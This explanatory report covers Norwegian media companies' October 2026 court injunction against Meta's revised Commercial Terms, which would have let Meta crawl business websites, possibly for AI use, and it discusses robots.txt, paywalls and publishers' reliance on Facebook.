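# The Norwegian media companies' preliminary injunction against Meta's revised commercial terms

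## What happened, and who are the parties?

In late October 2026, ten Norwegian media organizations asked Oslo District Court to stop Meta, the American company that owns Facebook and Instagram, from changing its contract with organizations that use those services. They said the new terms would let Meta copy everything on their websites, including subscriber-only articles, and use it for artificial intelligence (AI). Tomter and Aasen (2026) reported the request on the morning of 27 October in *Norske mediebedrifter tar Meta til retten*, an article for the public broadcaster NRK. On 28 October the court forbade Meta's Irish company to introduce the change until the courts have finally decided whether it is lawful. Meta had already postponed the change from 30 October to 20 November, and after the order it postponed it again without setting a new date.

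### Some basic concepts

The contract, which Meta calls the Commercial Terms, applies to business accounts, meaning Facebook or Instagram accounts run by organizations rather than private individuals. A newspaper uses one to post links to its articles, and a hairdresser or an online shop uses one to reach customers. The revised terms would therefore have affected many businesses outside the press. *Norske mediehus vant frem mot Meta i retten* (Aarli-Grøndalen, 2026) reports that Mediebedriftenes Landsforening (MBL), the Norwegian Media Businesses' Association, stressed this point when the ruling came.

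Publishers were alarmed by the link between the account and their own websites. *Schibsted och NRK drar Meta inför rätta* (Colliander, 2026) reports that, in MBL's reading, the terms would let Meta fetch all content from any website connected to a business account. Meta would do this by crawling, also known as scraping, in which software automatically visits and copies web pages. A crawler requests a page much as a browser does, stores what comes back and follows the links to further pages. Search engines use crawlers to build their indexes, and AI developers use them to gather much of their training text.

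Website owners normally use robots.txt to keep crawlers away. This small text file lists the pages that all crawlers, or only particular ones, should not visit. It cannot physically block a crawler, so it works only if the crawler's operator chooses to honour it. A written promise therefore mattered a great deal to the Norwegian publishers. A Meta spokesperson told Nieman Lab, an American publication about journalism, that owners could still block the company's crawler through robots.txt, but Colliander notes, citing the same coverage, that the terms themselves contained no such assurance.

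A newspaper that depends on digital subscriptions sells access to the articles behind its paywall. A contractual right to collect those articles would not by itself get a crawler past the login page, but it would weaken the publisher's position if Meta obtained the text. MBL's chair, Lene Eltvik Vindfeld, warned that Meta would use what the media companies had paid for to build AI services that compete directly with them.

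The ten organizations asked for a preliminary injunction (*midlertidig forføyning*), a temporary court order that protects a claim until a court has decided it. A court can grant one when the ordinary lawsuit, called the main action, would come too late to prevent the harm. It decides quickly and on a provisional view of the evidence, and the main action can still end the other way. Some of the international coverage did not clearly separate the two. Euronews' *Norwegian media sue Meta over plans to use their journalism for AI* (2026), for instance, presented the request as a lawsuit against Meta, which is fair as shorthand but could lead a reader to think that the court would make a final ruling on the legality of the terms that week.

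### The ten applicants

The applicants, as Tomter and Aasen list them, cover most kinds of Norwegian news organization:

- **NRK**, the public broadcaster, which the state finances.
- **TV 2**, the main commercial television company.
- **Schibsted**, a newspaper group with the national titles VG and Aftenposten in Norway and Aftonbladet and Svenska Dagbladet in Sweden.
- **Amedia**, a large owner of local and regional newspapers, among them Bergensavisen in Bergen.
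- **Polaris**, a regional newspaper group whose best-known title is Adresseavisen in Trondheim.
- **Aller**, the Norwegian arm of a Danish magazine house and the publisher of the tabloid Dagbladet.
- **Dagens Næringsliv** (DN), the leading business daily.
- **Mentor Medier**, a smaller group that publishes the Christian daily Vårt Land.
- **NTB**, the national news agency, which sells its reports to other media.
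- **Hordaland Folkeblad**, a local paper from the Hardanger district in western Norway.

Several of these companies compete hard for readers and advertising. NTB's editor-in-chief and chief executive, Tina Mari Flem, called it historic that the industry had united behind the case.

The media companies have different stakes. NRK, for example, has no subscriptions to protect. Its legal director, Olav Nyhus, told Tomter and Aasen that NRK did not want its content to strengthen Meta's platforms further, and that NRK's pages contain material that other people hold the rights to. If a contract requires the account holder to give permission for a whole website, NRK may therefore be unable to give it.

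The news agency NTB does not publish directly on Facebook or Instagram, Flem said, but several of its customers do, and they can publish NTB's material there too. NTB could therefore lose control of its text through contracts that other companies had accepted.

According to Colliander, Schibsted already has a partnership with OpenAI under which Aftonbladet, Svenska Dagbladet and VG supply news to ChatGPT, and several of the other groups also have paid AI agreements. Their complaint is therefore about who decides whether AI companies can use their journalism, and for what payment, rather than about such use in itself. EconoTimes' *Norwegian Media Groups Seek Court Order Pausing Meta Terms* (2026) quotes the view of Guro Valland, the editor of Bergensavisen, that Meta must ask permission, make agreements and "respect a no".

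### MBL's role

MBL is the trade association of Norwegian media companies and belongs to NHO, the country's largest employers' organization. MBL coordinated the case and spoke publicly for the industry, mostly through Vindfeld, but the ten organizations above were the applicants in court.

Alongside the court case, MBL demanded that Meta commit in its terms to respecting technical reservations such as robots.txt, and that any use of journalism for AI training require a separate, voluntary and paid agreement. It also demanded that media companies that decline not be penalised with reduced reach or exclusion from the platforms. These demands go well beyond the request to the court, which was only to delay the revised terms until a court had assessed their legality. Such an injunction keeps the old contract in place but does not oblige Meta to sign a licence with anyone or to write robots.txt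 into its terms.

At the same time, MBL was in a dispute with Meta over fraudulent advertising, separate from the one over the Commercial Terms. In MBL's *Varsler søksmål mot Meta* (2026), the association and NRK threatened to sue and demanded that Meta stop fraudulent advertisements that misuse the names, logos and journalism of Norwegian media. They gave the company until 2 November to answer.

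### Why the defendant is an Irish company

The court ordered Meta Platforms Ireland Limited not to put the change into effect until its legality is *rettskraftig avgjort*, meaning settled by a decision no longer open to ordinary appeal. ABC Nyheter's *Norske medier vant fram med krav mot Meta i retten* (2026), a report from NTB, quotes this central sentence of the order.

The media companies most likely named Meta's Dublin subsidiary as the defendant, rather than its California parent, Meta Platforms, Inc., because the subsidiary provides Facebook and Instagram in the European Economic Area, the single market that joins Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein to the European Union. A Norwegian newspaper with a Facebook page would therefore ordinarily have its contract with the Irish company, and an injunction against changing that contract has to bind the company that would change it.

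Meta rejected the publishers' description of the terms. It had told Reuters that the move to 20 November would give it more time to explain what would and would not change, and that the terms did not override the preferences website owners express through robots.txt. After the ruling, a spokesperson told NRK that the company was keen to do this the right way, and *Oslo tingrett sa nei til Meta* (Skipperø, 2026) reports that Meta intended to talk thoroughly with the media before changing its rules.

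### Chronology

- **16 October 2026.** Meta edits the revised terms. By Nieman Lab's account it removes the word "train" and describes advertising and business products as the uses for crawled content.
- **By 27 October.** Meta moves the start of the terms from 30 October to 20 November, after criticism from media and politicians in the United States and Europe.
- **26 or 27 October.** The ten organizations probably file their request with Oslo District Court.
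- **27 October.** NRK reports the request shortly before seven in the morning, and Amedia confirms it in a statement the same day.
- **28 October.** The court grants the injunction and orders Meta to pay 1.2 million kroner in legal costs. By that night Meta has left the new starting date open, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Leaves Commercial Terms Rollout Date Open as Norwegian Court Pauses Changes* (2026).
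- **10 November.** Sweden's competition authority closes its own inquiry into the terms because Meta has paused them. As Colliander (2026), in *Meta backar*, reports, the authority stresses that it has not examined whether they are lawful.

The filing date in this list is an inference. The best evidence is MBL's *Norwegian Media Companies Prevail in Court Against Meta* (2026), which appeared on Wednesday 28 October and places the legal action in "this week". If MBL meant the filing itself, and not just the announcement, the request reached the court on Monday or Tuesday and the court took no more than about two days, which is very fast even for a procedure designed to be quick.

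Thomas Höppner, a German competition lawyer, suggested to Nieman Lab that Meta might have postponed the new terms to 20 November to lower the risk of this kind of injunction, because a court may find that a matter is not urgent if those affected wait too long to act. The Norwegian applicants went to court more than three weeks before that date.

### Was Norway the first country to take the terms to court?

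MBL's *Norske mediehus går til retten for å stoppe Meta* (2026) calls Norway the first country in the world to ask a court to stop the new terms. Tomter and Aasen report the same claim from NRK and MBL, but with the qualification "as far as they know". The qualified version is safer, because both organisations are interested parties and it is hard to be sure what has been filed in courts elsewhere.

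Publishers had sued Meta before, and in larger numbers. More than 80 Spanish media companies sought 550 million euros from it in Madrid, and Fortune's *The €550 million lawsuit against Meta by Spanish media publications* (2024) reported that the trial was due in October 2025. In France, 67 media organizations representing some 200 publications sued Meta in a Paris commercial court. The law firm Scott+Scott's announcement, *200 French Media Publications File Suit Against Meta*, describes the suit as the first joint action of its kind in French history.

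Neither case contradicts the Norwegian claim. The Spanish companies alleged that Meta had broken European data protection rules, which require users' consent for personalised advertising, and the French companies wanted compensation for losses they attributed to unfair advertising practices. Both groups sought money for things Meta had already done, whereas the Norwegian applicants asked a court to intervene before a contract changed. The change had been due only on 30 October, so others had had little time to go to court first. Publishers in other countries had objected to the revised terms by then, and the Swedish authority looked into them, but neither a complaint to the company nor a regulator's inquiry is a court case.

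## What would the revised terms have allowed Meta to do?

The dispute is about one new paragraph in Section 1 of the revised terms. Meta published the text in advance on a preview page, but Tameez (2026), in *Meta pulls down controversial terms of service*, reports that the company took the page down on 5 November, when it paused the change. *Meta's new terms let it crawl business websites to train AI* (Rijo, 2026) printed the whole paragraph from the UK English edition. *Meta Removes AI Scraping Language From Commercial Terms* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) quotes the American edition, which differs only in spelling and commas.

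The paragraph's two sentences give Meta permission to crawl certain websites and to use what it collects there. Rijo found nothing like it in the terms now in force, which date from 6 March 2024. Section 1 of those terms deals only with content that a business posts, shares or uploads on Meta's services. It does not cover an article on a newspaper's own website until the newspaper puts it on Facebook or Instagram.

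### Who would have agreed

The Commercial Terms apply to anyone who uses a Meta product "for business or commercial purposes". *Your Facebook page now comes with a licence to your website* (Heaton, 2026) lists what Meta counts as such use, including running advertisements, selling products, developing apps and using Meta's measurement tools. Managing a Page alone is enough, "regardless of the entity type", so a newspaper that has never bought an advertisement from Meta would still have had to accept the new paragraph. According to Bot Mutiny, Nieman Lab reported that virtually every news organization has at least one account of this kind.

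Account holders would have accepted the revised terms by continuing to use Meta's products for business after the starting date, without having to click on anything. Meta told those who disagreed to stop using its products for business. ConductAtlas' *Provision record*, an entry in an archive of companies' terms, shows the same rule in the March 2024 version. Account holders who kept posting in 2024 accepted rules about their posts, but in 2026 they would also have accepted rules about their websites.

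Under the revised terms, a company could not refuse the crawling paragraph and keep its account. Benjamin Sobel, a law professor at the University of Wisconsin, compared this to tying, in which a seller supplies one product only to customers who also accept another.

### Which websites count as connected to an account

Meta's permission would have covered websites "associated with your products or services", a phrase the terms do not define. Rijo points out that a shop could take it to mean only its product pages, while a publisher could take it to mean its entire site. The publisher's reading seems hard to avoid, because a newspaper's product is its journalism and almost every page it puts online is associated with that product.

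The clause also covers any web address "made available through your or users' use" of Meta's products, whether or not the account holder owns the website. When a reader posts a link to an article on Facebook, the article's address becomes available in this way. The News/Media Alliance, an association of more than 2,000 American publishers, concluded in *An Open Letter to Mark Zuckerberg* (2026) that the permission appears to cover every article a reader shares.

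This wording probably claims more rights for Meta than a contract can grant. A hairdresser who shares a newspaper article, for example, has no rights in the article to give away, and Rijo notes that Meta does not explain in its documents how a business could grant permission for a website it does not run.

NRK's concern about other people's rights also applies to third-party content on a publisher's own website. According to the News/Media Alliance, Section 6a of the revised terms requires publishers to indemnify Meta, or cover its costs, if a third party makes a claim over the use of such content. A newspaper could therefore have had to pay Meta's costs after giving it permission to use material that the newspaper had no right to license.

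### What Meta could collect

The clause allows Meta to "access, index, cache, analyse, collect, retrieve or crawl" the websites and "any content available through them", without distinguishing between text, pictures and video. MBL accurately described the wording when it told Tomter and Aasen that Meta would gain the right to scrape every article, picture and video its members publish. Meta could also "periodically pull updates", so the permission covers repeated visits, and it extends to any company that crawls on Meta's behalf.

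The same article reports MBL's view that the right would include material behind paywalls. The terms do not mention paywalls, so this is less clear. MBL's best support is a provision that lets Meta "create test credentials", meaning a username and password for the website. James Grimmelmann, a professor of digital and information law at Cornell, told Nieman Lab that this would technically allow Meta to "sign up as a fake user" and get past a registration wall.

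Anyone can get past a registration wall by creating a free account, so a test login would be enough to give Meta access. To get past a paywall, Meta would also need a subscription, a free trial or help from the publisher. Meta declined to tell Nieman Lab whether it would use the credentials to bypass paywalls.

The clause does not limit the credentials to testing, though that may be the innocent reason Meta wants them. Developers often create test accounts to check that a login or checkout works, and Meta might want to do this on the websites of shops that advertise with it. But if Meta obtained subscriber articles, it could argue that the publisher had authorised it to collect any content available through the site. MBL's claim about paywalled material is therefore right about what the terms would permit.

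### The edit of 16 October

The first version allowed Meta to use the collected material to "provide, develop, improve, research, train and maintain the integrity of" its products, which it called Meta Company Products. Nieman Lab found that Meta's general terms of service list "AI at Meta" as one of the company's products. Grimmelmann concluded that the clause clearly let Meta train AI on any content from publishers' sites, and possibly use some of it to compete with them.

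On Friday 16 October, the day after Nieman Lab published its report, Meta removed the word "train" and limited the uses to advertising and business products. Bot Mutiny, relying on The Verge, dates the edit to Saturday 17 October. Nieman Lab's date is probably more reliable because its account specifies that the new version appeared on Friday afternoon.

The edited terms still gave Meta permission to crawl, though some of the coverage left this unclear. Southern (2026), in *Meta Drops Training From Its Crawl Clause And Keeps The Crawl*, reported on 19 October that the permission remained. Three days later, the News/Media Alliance quoted it in full, including the part about test credentials.

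| | Terms in force since March 2024 | Revised terms, first version | Revised terms after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crawling of websites | No provision | Sites associated with the business or made available through Meta's products | Unchanged |
| Test credentials | No provision | Allowed | Allowed |
| Purposes for crawled content | No provision | Providing, developing, improving, researching, training and maintaining the integrity of Meta Company Products | Developing, improving, researching and maintaining advertising and business products |
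| Content posted on Meta's services | Display, distribution and delivery | Also derivative works, and the development and improvement of Meta Company Products | Development and improvement of Meta Company Products still included |

Meta described the edit as a clarification. Its spokesperson Daniel Roberts told The Verge that the crawling terms had only ever applied to "our ads and business products". The first version gives this some support, because its list of products ended with the words "provided under these Commercial Terms". If those words limit the entire list, the first version already excluded consumer products such as a general chatbot. But they could also limit only the "services and features" named just before them, so a publisher deciding whether to accept the terms could not safely assume that consumer products were excluded.

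### What the edit leaves open about AI

The edit narrowed the clause. Under the final wording, Meta would struggle to justify using a newspaper's archive solely to train a consumer chatbot. Vindfeld's warning that Meta would build competing AI services from the publishers' work therefore fits the first version better than the edited one. However, the edited terms do not necessarily keep journalism out of AI, for several reasons.

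Removing the reference to training from the list of permitted uses does not forbid training. The words "develop" and "improve" remain, and both ordinarily describe what a company does when it trains a model on new material. Ruling out training would have required an explicit exclusion in the edited clause.

It is also unclear what counts as an advertising or business product. The News/Media Alliance points out that the terms don't define the expression, and Grimmelmann called the wording "still broad enough to drive a truck through". At least some of these products use AI. One of the four documents Meta planned to update together was called the Ad Creative Generative AI Terms, and according to the Alliance, the revised Commercial Terms also introduced a set of tools called Business Agents. The edited clause would seem to clearly cover using news articles to improve a program that writes advertisements.

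A limit on purposes is hard to apply to AI models because companies often build several products on the same model. If Meta used articles to improve a language model for its advertising tools and then used that model in its assistant, Meta AI, it could argue that it had collected the articles for a permitted purpose. A publisher could reply that the permission did not cover the later use. The published quotations from the edited clause do not settle which argument is right.

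The edit concerned only the material that Meta crawls. A separate sentence in the revised terms lets Meta use what a business posts on Meta's services for all Meta Company Products, not only for advertising. A newspaper that uploads a video to Facebook would have given Meta broader rights in the video than in an article it only links to. The practical change for posted material may be modest. Meta can already use ordinary users' public posts to train AI, according to ABC News' *Meta delays new business terms after outcry over potential web scraping* (2026).

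### Meta's reading

Meta says the clause is meant for online shops. Its vice president of communications, Andy Stone, wrote on X on 16 October that the company wanted accurate information about products for sale on other websites when it recommends advertisements and content, and that the update was "not about scraping news sites".

This plausibly explains why someone at Meta wrote the paragraph. Shops change their prices and run out of sizes, so an advertising system has to revisit their pages to keep its information correct. Indexing, caching and regular updates all suit that task. But the clause does not mention shops, prices or goods for sale, and it contains no exception for news. Even Stone's explanation refers to recommending content as well as advertisements.

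Meta also says that nothing changed. A spokesperson said the company had only brought together crawling provisions that were previously scattered across several sets of terms, including those for generative AI in advertisements. *Meta Commercial Terms allow AI crawling from Oct 30* (Kubicki, 2026) shows that this is partly right. The Self-Serve Ad Terms of August 2025, which apply to businesses that buy advertisements through Meta's own tools, already let Meta crawl advertisers' websites, but the Commercial Terms did not. Moving the permission there would have extended it from advertisers to everyone with a business account. *Meta's New Terms Expand Crawling Rights Beyond Advertisers* (Southern, 2026) likewise describes the change as widening rights that ad buyers had already granted.

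The effect on a Norwegian publisher would have depended on what it had agreed to before. A newspaper that advertises subscriptions on Facebook had probably already accepted some crawling of its site, while one that only manages a Page had not.

Stone's fuller statement was that there was "no change to how Meta uses web crawlers". This could be true without answering the publishers, who were objecting to a change in what the contract allows. Meta could keep using its crawlers as before and still gain permission to use them differently later.

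Such permission is valuable even for pages that any crawler can reach, because a company that copies articles without it has to rely on an exception in copyright law. The main exception in the United States is fair use, and American courts have given mixed answers on whether AI training qualifies. *Meta’s New Business Terms Appear to Supersede Opt-Outs for A.I. Training* (Heer, 2026) suggested that the terms were meant to protect Meta from that uncertainty. Maria Pallante, who heads the Association of American Publishers, said that by asking for permission Meta was implicitly acknowledging that it needed permission. That is less certain, because companies often ask for rights they may not need in order to avoid a dispute. European law has its own exceptions, so the American cases would not decide the matter for the Norwegian publishers.

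### Does robots.txt still work?

The wording of Meta's assurance about robots.txt changed during October. In Meta's first reply to Nieman Lab, a spokesperson said owners could use the file to "manage how their content is accessed". After the edit, Roberts said they could use it "to signal their preferences", and Meta used similar words to Reuters on 23 October. The later wording is weaker because a company can ignore a signal. The difference may be accidental, but a written term would have settled it.

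*Meta delays website-crawling terms to Nov 20 after publisher complaints* (Rijo, 2026) found no mention of robots.txt in the preview text that day. The text therefore does not say what happens when an account holder authorises crawling in the contract but uses robots.txt to ask crawlers to stay away.

Meta's public position implies that it may crawl a connected website except where robots.txt disallows it. The contrary argument is that the owner has expressly agreed to crawling, and that an agreement between two parties outweighs a general request to all crawlers. *Meta Revises Its Commercial Terms of Service Again* (Heer, 2026) quotes legal experts who told Nieman Lab after the edit that the permission could potentially supersede robots.txt. The wording of the terms does not support a much firmer conclusion.

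A term in the contract would have given each account holder a right against Meta. If Meta had then crawled an excluded page, the publisher could have sued for breach of contract to stop the crawling or get compensation. Meta could still have changed the term later, after giving notice, because continued use counts as acceptance.

A spokesperson's statement describes only what the company does at the time. Meta can change its practice without amending any document, and a publisher might learn of the change only from its server logs, which record page requests and who made them. In court, the publisher would have to argue that the statement was a binding commitment, or at least that it shows how to read the clause. A judge might give some weight to assurances that Meta repeated in public, but the publisher would still start from a contract that allows Meta to crawl.

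Some evidence supports Meta's account of its practice. Meta's documentation for web developers describes a crawler, Meta-WebIndexer, that Meta uses to improve Meta AI's search results. Meta tells website owners that allowing this crawler in robots.txt helps Meta cite their content, which implies that not allowing the crawler has some effect. Meta therefore presents robots.txt as the way to allow or refuse at least one of its AI-related crawlers.

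The first of the News/Media Alliance's two practical objections was that the terms do not restrict Meta to crawlers that identify themselves. Many robots.txt files set rules for crawlers by name, and those rules do not apply to a crawler that uses a different name. A rule blocking all crawlers would close this gap, but it would also block search engines, which most newspapers want to allow.

The other objection concerns Meta's advertising crawler. According to the Alliance, publishers generally have to let it access their sites for their advertisements to work, and the terms do not limit how Meta may use what it collects. If so, a publisher could not use robots.txt to protect its articles without harming its own marketing.

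The Alliance wrote that if Meta did not intend to scrape news sites, it should not object to committing to that in the terms. This is a fair challenge, although a company could have ordinary reasons to hesitate. Once the promise was in the contract, a single faulty crawler could put Meta in breach of its agreements with a very large number of businesses at once. The terms could be drafted to reduce that risk, for instance by giving Meta time to correct mistakes.

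### One newspaper under both readings

Suppose a small local newspaper runs a Facebook Page and posts links there every day. Its website has short news items that anyone can read and longer articles for subscribers. Some pages include NTB reports and photographs by freelancers. The newspaper uses its robots.txt file to ask all of Meta's crawlers to stay away from the entire site. The morning after the revised terms take effect, the editor posts a link without having read them, and the newspaper has then agreed to the terms.

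On the publishers' reading, the editor has authorised Meta to crawl the whole website, and the robots.txt file no longer counts as a refusal. Meta may copy the free articles and return for new ones. It may also create an account on the site and collect any subscriber articles the account gives access to. Under the edited clause, it may use the material to develop advertising and business products, including AI-based ones. If a freelancer makes a claim against Meta for using their photograph, the newspaper may have to pay.

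On Meta's reading, the newspaper would be in practically the same position under the revised terms as before. Meta's crawlers would find the robots.txt file and leave the site. Meta would collect neither free nor subscriber articles, and the newspaper has no goods for sale that Meta would need to know about.

The readings differ less if the newspaper wants to sell subscriptions through advertisements on Facebook. If the News/Media Alliance is right, the newspaper will then have to let in Meta's advertising crawler. It could open only the page with the subscription offer and keep the articles closed, which would give it reasonable protection as long as Meta follows the file. If it opens the entire site to that crawler, it has little protection even under Meta's reading, because the newspaper has itself let the crawler in and the contract places few limits on what Meta may do with the articles.

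Suppose that two years later the newspaper finds in its logs that a Meta crawler has copied thousands of free articles despite the newspaper's robots.txt file. Under the March 2024 terms, a newspaper that had bought no advertisements could say that it had never given permission and had used the file to ask Meta to stay away. Under the revised terms, Meta could reply with the authorisation in Section 1, and the newspaper would have to answer with its robots.txt file and Meta's press statements from October 2026. It might still win, but its case would be harder, even if Meta had been sincere when it made the statements.

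### The move from 30 October to 20 November

Pressure on Meta grew quickly after the edit. By 21 October British politicians and German publishers were calling on regulators to pause the terms. Publishers and advertisers also complained to EU and UK competition authorities. On 22 October the News/Media Alliance sent its letter, demanding that Meta withdraw the revised terms altogether and asking for a public answer by the 26th. The association's press release asked only for the removal of the crawling provision, as Rijo (2026) notes in *News/Media Alliance gives Meta until Oct 26 to answer on crawling terms*.

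Meta announced the delay in an email to Reuters on Friday 23 October, a week before the terms were due to take effect. The Self-Serve Ad Terms also moved to 20 November. Meta said it would use the extra time to explain the terms, including its use of crawlers, but did not offer to change them. Southern (2026), in *Meta Delays The Terms That Let It Crawl Business Sites*, confirmed on 26 October that the permission to crawl had not changed.

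Reuters judged that the delay could stave off action by regulators. This fits Meta's explanation, since a company that believes others have misread its terms has good reason to explain them before regulators intervene. Höppner may also be right that Meta wanted to make an injunction less likely, but Meta has not confirmed this.

The European Commission welcomed the postponement. The European Publishers Council thought it was not enough and, with other groups, still wanted regulators to suspend the terms while they investigated. Its executive director, Angela Mills Wade, told Reuters that a business page should not give Meta general rights over a publisher's website and archive, and that Meta should need separate permission for any use beyond what the requested service requires. A clause based on that principle could have let Meta check prices in an online shop without letting it use a newspaper's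 articles.

On the evening of the announcement, the UK version of Meta's preview page still gave 30 October as the starting date. When the Norwegian publishers went to court a few days later, the terms still had the wording of 16 October, but with a new starting date.

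## Why did the publishers not simply refuse or leave?

A business could not refuse the crawling clause and keep its account, so a publisher that objected had to leave. Colliander reports MBL's view that leaving meant deleting the account and losing contact with the Norwegians who use Facebook and Instagram.

To escape the terms, a publisher would have had to do more than close its Facebook page. According to Aarli-Grøndalen (2026), in *Meta utsetter omstridte vilkår etter press fra mediebransjen*, the terms also applied to websites linked to business accounts on WhatsApp and Threads, two other Meta services. They would still have bound a newspaper that gave up Facebook but kept Instagram. Leaving a page idle probably would not have avoided them either, since Meta counts merely managing a Page as business use.

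A newspaper that left completely would not have agreed to the revised terms, so it could still object to any crawling. Its readers could go on sharing links to its articles. But it would lose its followers and could no longer post or advertise subscriptions on Meta's services.

MBL's argument, as Colliander reports it, covers only the lost contact with users, but it is easy to see how that could lead to lost income. Someone who follows a link in a post either reads a free article with advertisements beside it or meets a paywall, and a few of those who meet the paywall subscribe. Without the posts, there are fewer such visits, though it is much harder to establish how many fewer and how much money they are worth.

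### The reasons NRK and MBL gave

Tomter and Aasen asked NRK's legal director, Olav Nyhus, whether the broadcaster could simply cancel its agreement with Facebook and Instagram. He said it was unfortunately not that simple, because NRK has an obligation to reach people and the media now depend on the platforms to distribute journalism.

It is harder for a public broadcaster like NRK than for a private newspaper to decide that some people are not worth reaching on Meta's terms, particularly people who seldom visit its own website. Accepting the terms was no easier, because other people held rights in NRK's content.

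Nyhus also said that Meta was destroying the economic basis of journalism, and called this frightening. The state finances NRK, so he was presumably thinking of the rest of the industry.

Lene Eltvik Vindfeld, MBL's chair, objected to Meta dictating the terms on which publishers can reach their audience. She also warned of competing AI services. If such a service can use a local paper's report to answer a question about last night's council meeting, readers have less reason to open the paper or pay for it, though the paper has still paid a reporter to cover the meeting.

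So far this competition is small but growing. *Stadig flere bruker KI til nyheter, viser ny MBL-rapport* (Aarli-Grøndalen, 2026) reports on MBL's survey of 1,017 adults, which ran from 17 August to 7 September 2026. In it, 21% said they had used AI services such as ChatGPT, Copilot or Perplexity to keep up with the news, up from 12% in 2024. Only 5% did so daily, and 58% never did. While 77% had high trust that news on Norwegian news sites and apps is true, only 17% said the same of AI services. Vindfeld's warning is therefore mainly about what Meta could build in the coming years.

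### How many Norwegians get news through Facebook?

The same survey contains some of the best evidence on how much the publishers depend on Facebook, and much of it is unhelpful to the applicants. It shows that Facebook reaches many Norwegians with news every day, but far fewer than it once did and fewer than the newspapers reach directly.

| Used daily for news | Earlier | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| National newspapers | 72% (2020) | 57% |
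| Local newspapers | 62% (2020) | 52% |
| NRK's news website | 46% (2020) | 37% |
| Facebook | 40% (2018) | 26% |

When MBL asked how online newspapers should deliver their content, seven in ten adults preferred the papers' own websites and apps, and 17% preferred social media. These results are more credible because MBL, which coordinated the court case, had no obvious interest in making Facebook look less important.

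Young adults differ from other age groups. Among those aged 18 to 29, 37% preferred to get newspapers' content through social media, down from 51% in 2024. The share of this group who called social media their most important news source fell from 26% to 15% over the same two years. Publishers still have good reason to worry about losing touch with people in their twenties, but the trend makes that worry less pressing.

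The other main source is the *Digital News Report*, an annual survey across 48 markets coordinated by the Reuters Institute at Oxford University. *Bruksmønstre for digitale nyheter* (Moe, Schefner and Bjørgan, 2026), from the University of Bergen, covers the Norwegian part. *Flere nordmenn unngår nyheter* (Aarli-Grøndalen, 2026) reports that 32% of Norwegians used Facebook for news, eight percentage points more than the year before. News use of Instagram also rose, but the article gives no percentage.

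The levels in the two surveys are consistent. Press Gazette, a British trade publication, shows that the Reuters Institute asks about use in the past week, so the institute's figure should be higher than MBL's daily one. The trends are harder to reconcile. Facebook may have lost news readers for years and then won some back, but Aarli-Grøndalen describes MBL's figure as part of a continuing decline. The surveys' results for the past year may conflict.

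Press Gazette links Facebook's renewed growth as a news source worldwide to an algorithm change last year that made publishers' content more prominent. If that also explains the Norwegian increase, Meta changed how many people saw the publishers' work without the publishers doing anything differently. This supports the applicants in one respect, since Meta alone decides how large Facebook's share of Norwegian news reading is, even if that share is modest.

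### How much traffic do the publishers receive?

Neither survey measures how many visits Facebook and Instagram send to Norwegian news sites, and neither Nyhus nor Vindfeld gave NRK a figure. This leaves a gap in the public case that the publishers depend on these platforms. The applicants were well placed to fill it, since each publisher can see in its own statistics where its visitors come from.

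The remaining evidence is mostly testimony. In *Metas halsgrep om norsk media løsner*, Gabriel Qvigstad Trampe (2026), a columnist and an adviser at the think tank Agenda, writes that people in the Norwegian media often say they are completely dependent on Facebook for clicks. He quotes the phrase to criticise the industry for letting things go so far.

Silvola (2026), in *Skal Facebook endelig frigjøre mediene fra lenkene?*, describes unstable traffic from Facebook, which sent many readers in some periods and few in others. Several media companies saw steep falls in 2024. Silvola links to an earlier article whose title attributes a sudden drop at Dagbladet to Facebook.

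Those falls can support either side. They show that Facebook had been supplying enough readers for the loss to hurt, but also that Dagbladet and the others could survive a large loss, since all of them are still publishing.

Leaving has also become riskier because search traffic is falling. *Søketrafikken faller kraftig for små nettaviser* (Aarli-Grøndalen, 2026) reports figures from Chartbeat, a company that measures traffic for news sites in many countries. Page views from Google Search fell by 34% between December 2024 and December 2025. Small sites lost 60% of their search traffic and large ones 22%. If Norwegian local papers have had the same experience, leaving Facebook now would remove a second source of visitors while the first is shrinking. However, Chartbeat concludes that publishers need stronger direct relationships with their readers, which is closer to an argument for leaving.

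### Why a small share of readers can still matter

Newspapers' finances depend less on visits than they used to. In 2025, Norwegian newspapers earned 8.1 billion kroner from their readers, nearly 57% of it from purely digital products, according to Norwegian Media Authority figures summarised in *Medieinntektene fortsatt under press* (Aarli-Grøndalen, 2026). At 150 of the country's 251 newspapers, more than half of reader revenue came from digital sources.

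A paper with paying subscribers has customers who come to it directly. MBL found that 70% of adults have access to at least one newspaper subscription in their household. MBL's *Lesertall Q2/26* (2026) reports that 75% of the population reads at least one newspaper every day. The papers would still have these readers if they closed their Facebook pages.

Newspapers have to replace subscribers who cancel, move away or die, and Facebook may matter more for finding new subscribers than for keeping old ones. In an invented example, a newspaper has 10,000 digital subscribers, loses a tenth of them every year and recruits 1,000 new ones, so the total stays level. If a fifth of the new subscribers first found the paper through Facebook and would not have found it another way, leaving Facebook would reduce recruitment to 800, and the total would fall by 200 in the first year.

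If the paper leaves, it recruits 800 subscribers a year. It has 9,800 after one year and 9,620 after two. The decline slows because fewer people are left to cancel, and the total settles near 8,000, a fifth below where it started. If the share were one in fifty, the paper would end up with 9,800. The applicants' argument about subscription sales depends heavily on this share, which they have not made public.

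Publishers can also recruit readers, including teenagers, without Meta. Amedia, one of the applicants, gives people aged 15 to 20 free digital access to its newspapers. By the end of 2025 the offer had reached 20% of that age group, according to Aarli-Grøndalen's article on the *Digital News Report*. Such a scheme costs money, though, and Amedia has a large group of local papers to offer.

The publishers are poorly placed to absorb losses from a mistake. The Norwegian media industry's total revenue fell by 11.2% in constant prices between 2021 and 2025, with the largest declines in newspapers and commercial television. Global companies such as Google and Facebook earned 13.5 billion kroner from Norwegian advertising in 2025, while Norwegian media businesses earned 8.4 billion. The publishers relied on Meta for readers, although it already competed with them for advertisers.

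On this evidence, most newspapers would probably lose something by leaving Meta, with the largest losses among papers that rely on casual visits and those trying to reach young readers. But "dependent" is too strong for the industry as a whole if it means that newspapers could not survive without Meta.

### Fjell-Ljom decides to leave

One newspaper, the local weekly Fjell-Ljom in Røros, had already announced that it would cut all ties to Meta from 1 January 2027 and permanently delete its Facebook page. *Norsk tidning lämnar Facebook efter Metas nya villkor* (2026), in the Swedish trade magazine Journalisten, calls it the first Nordic paper to close its page after Meta changed the terms.

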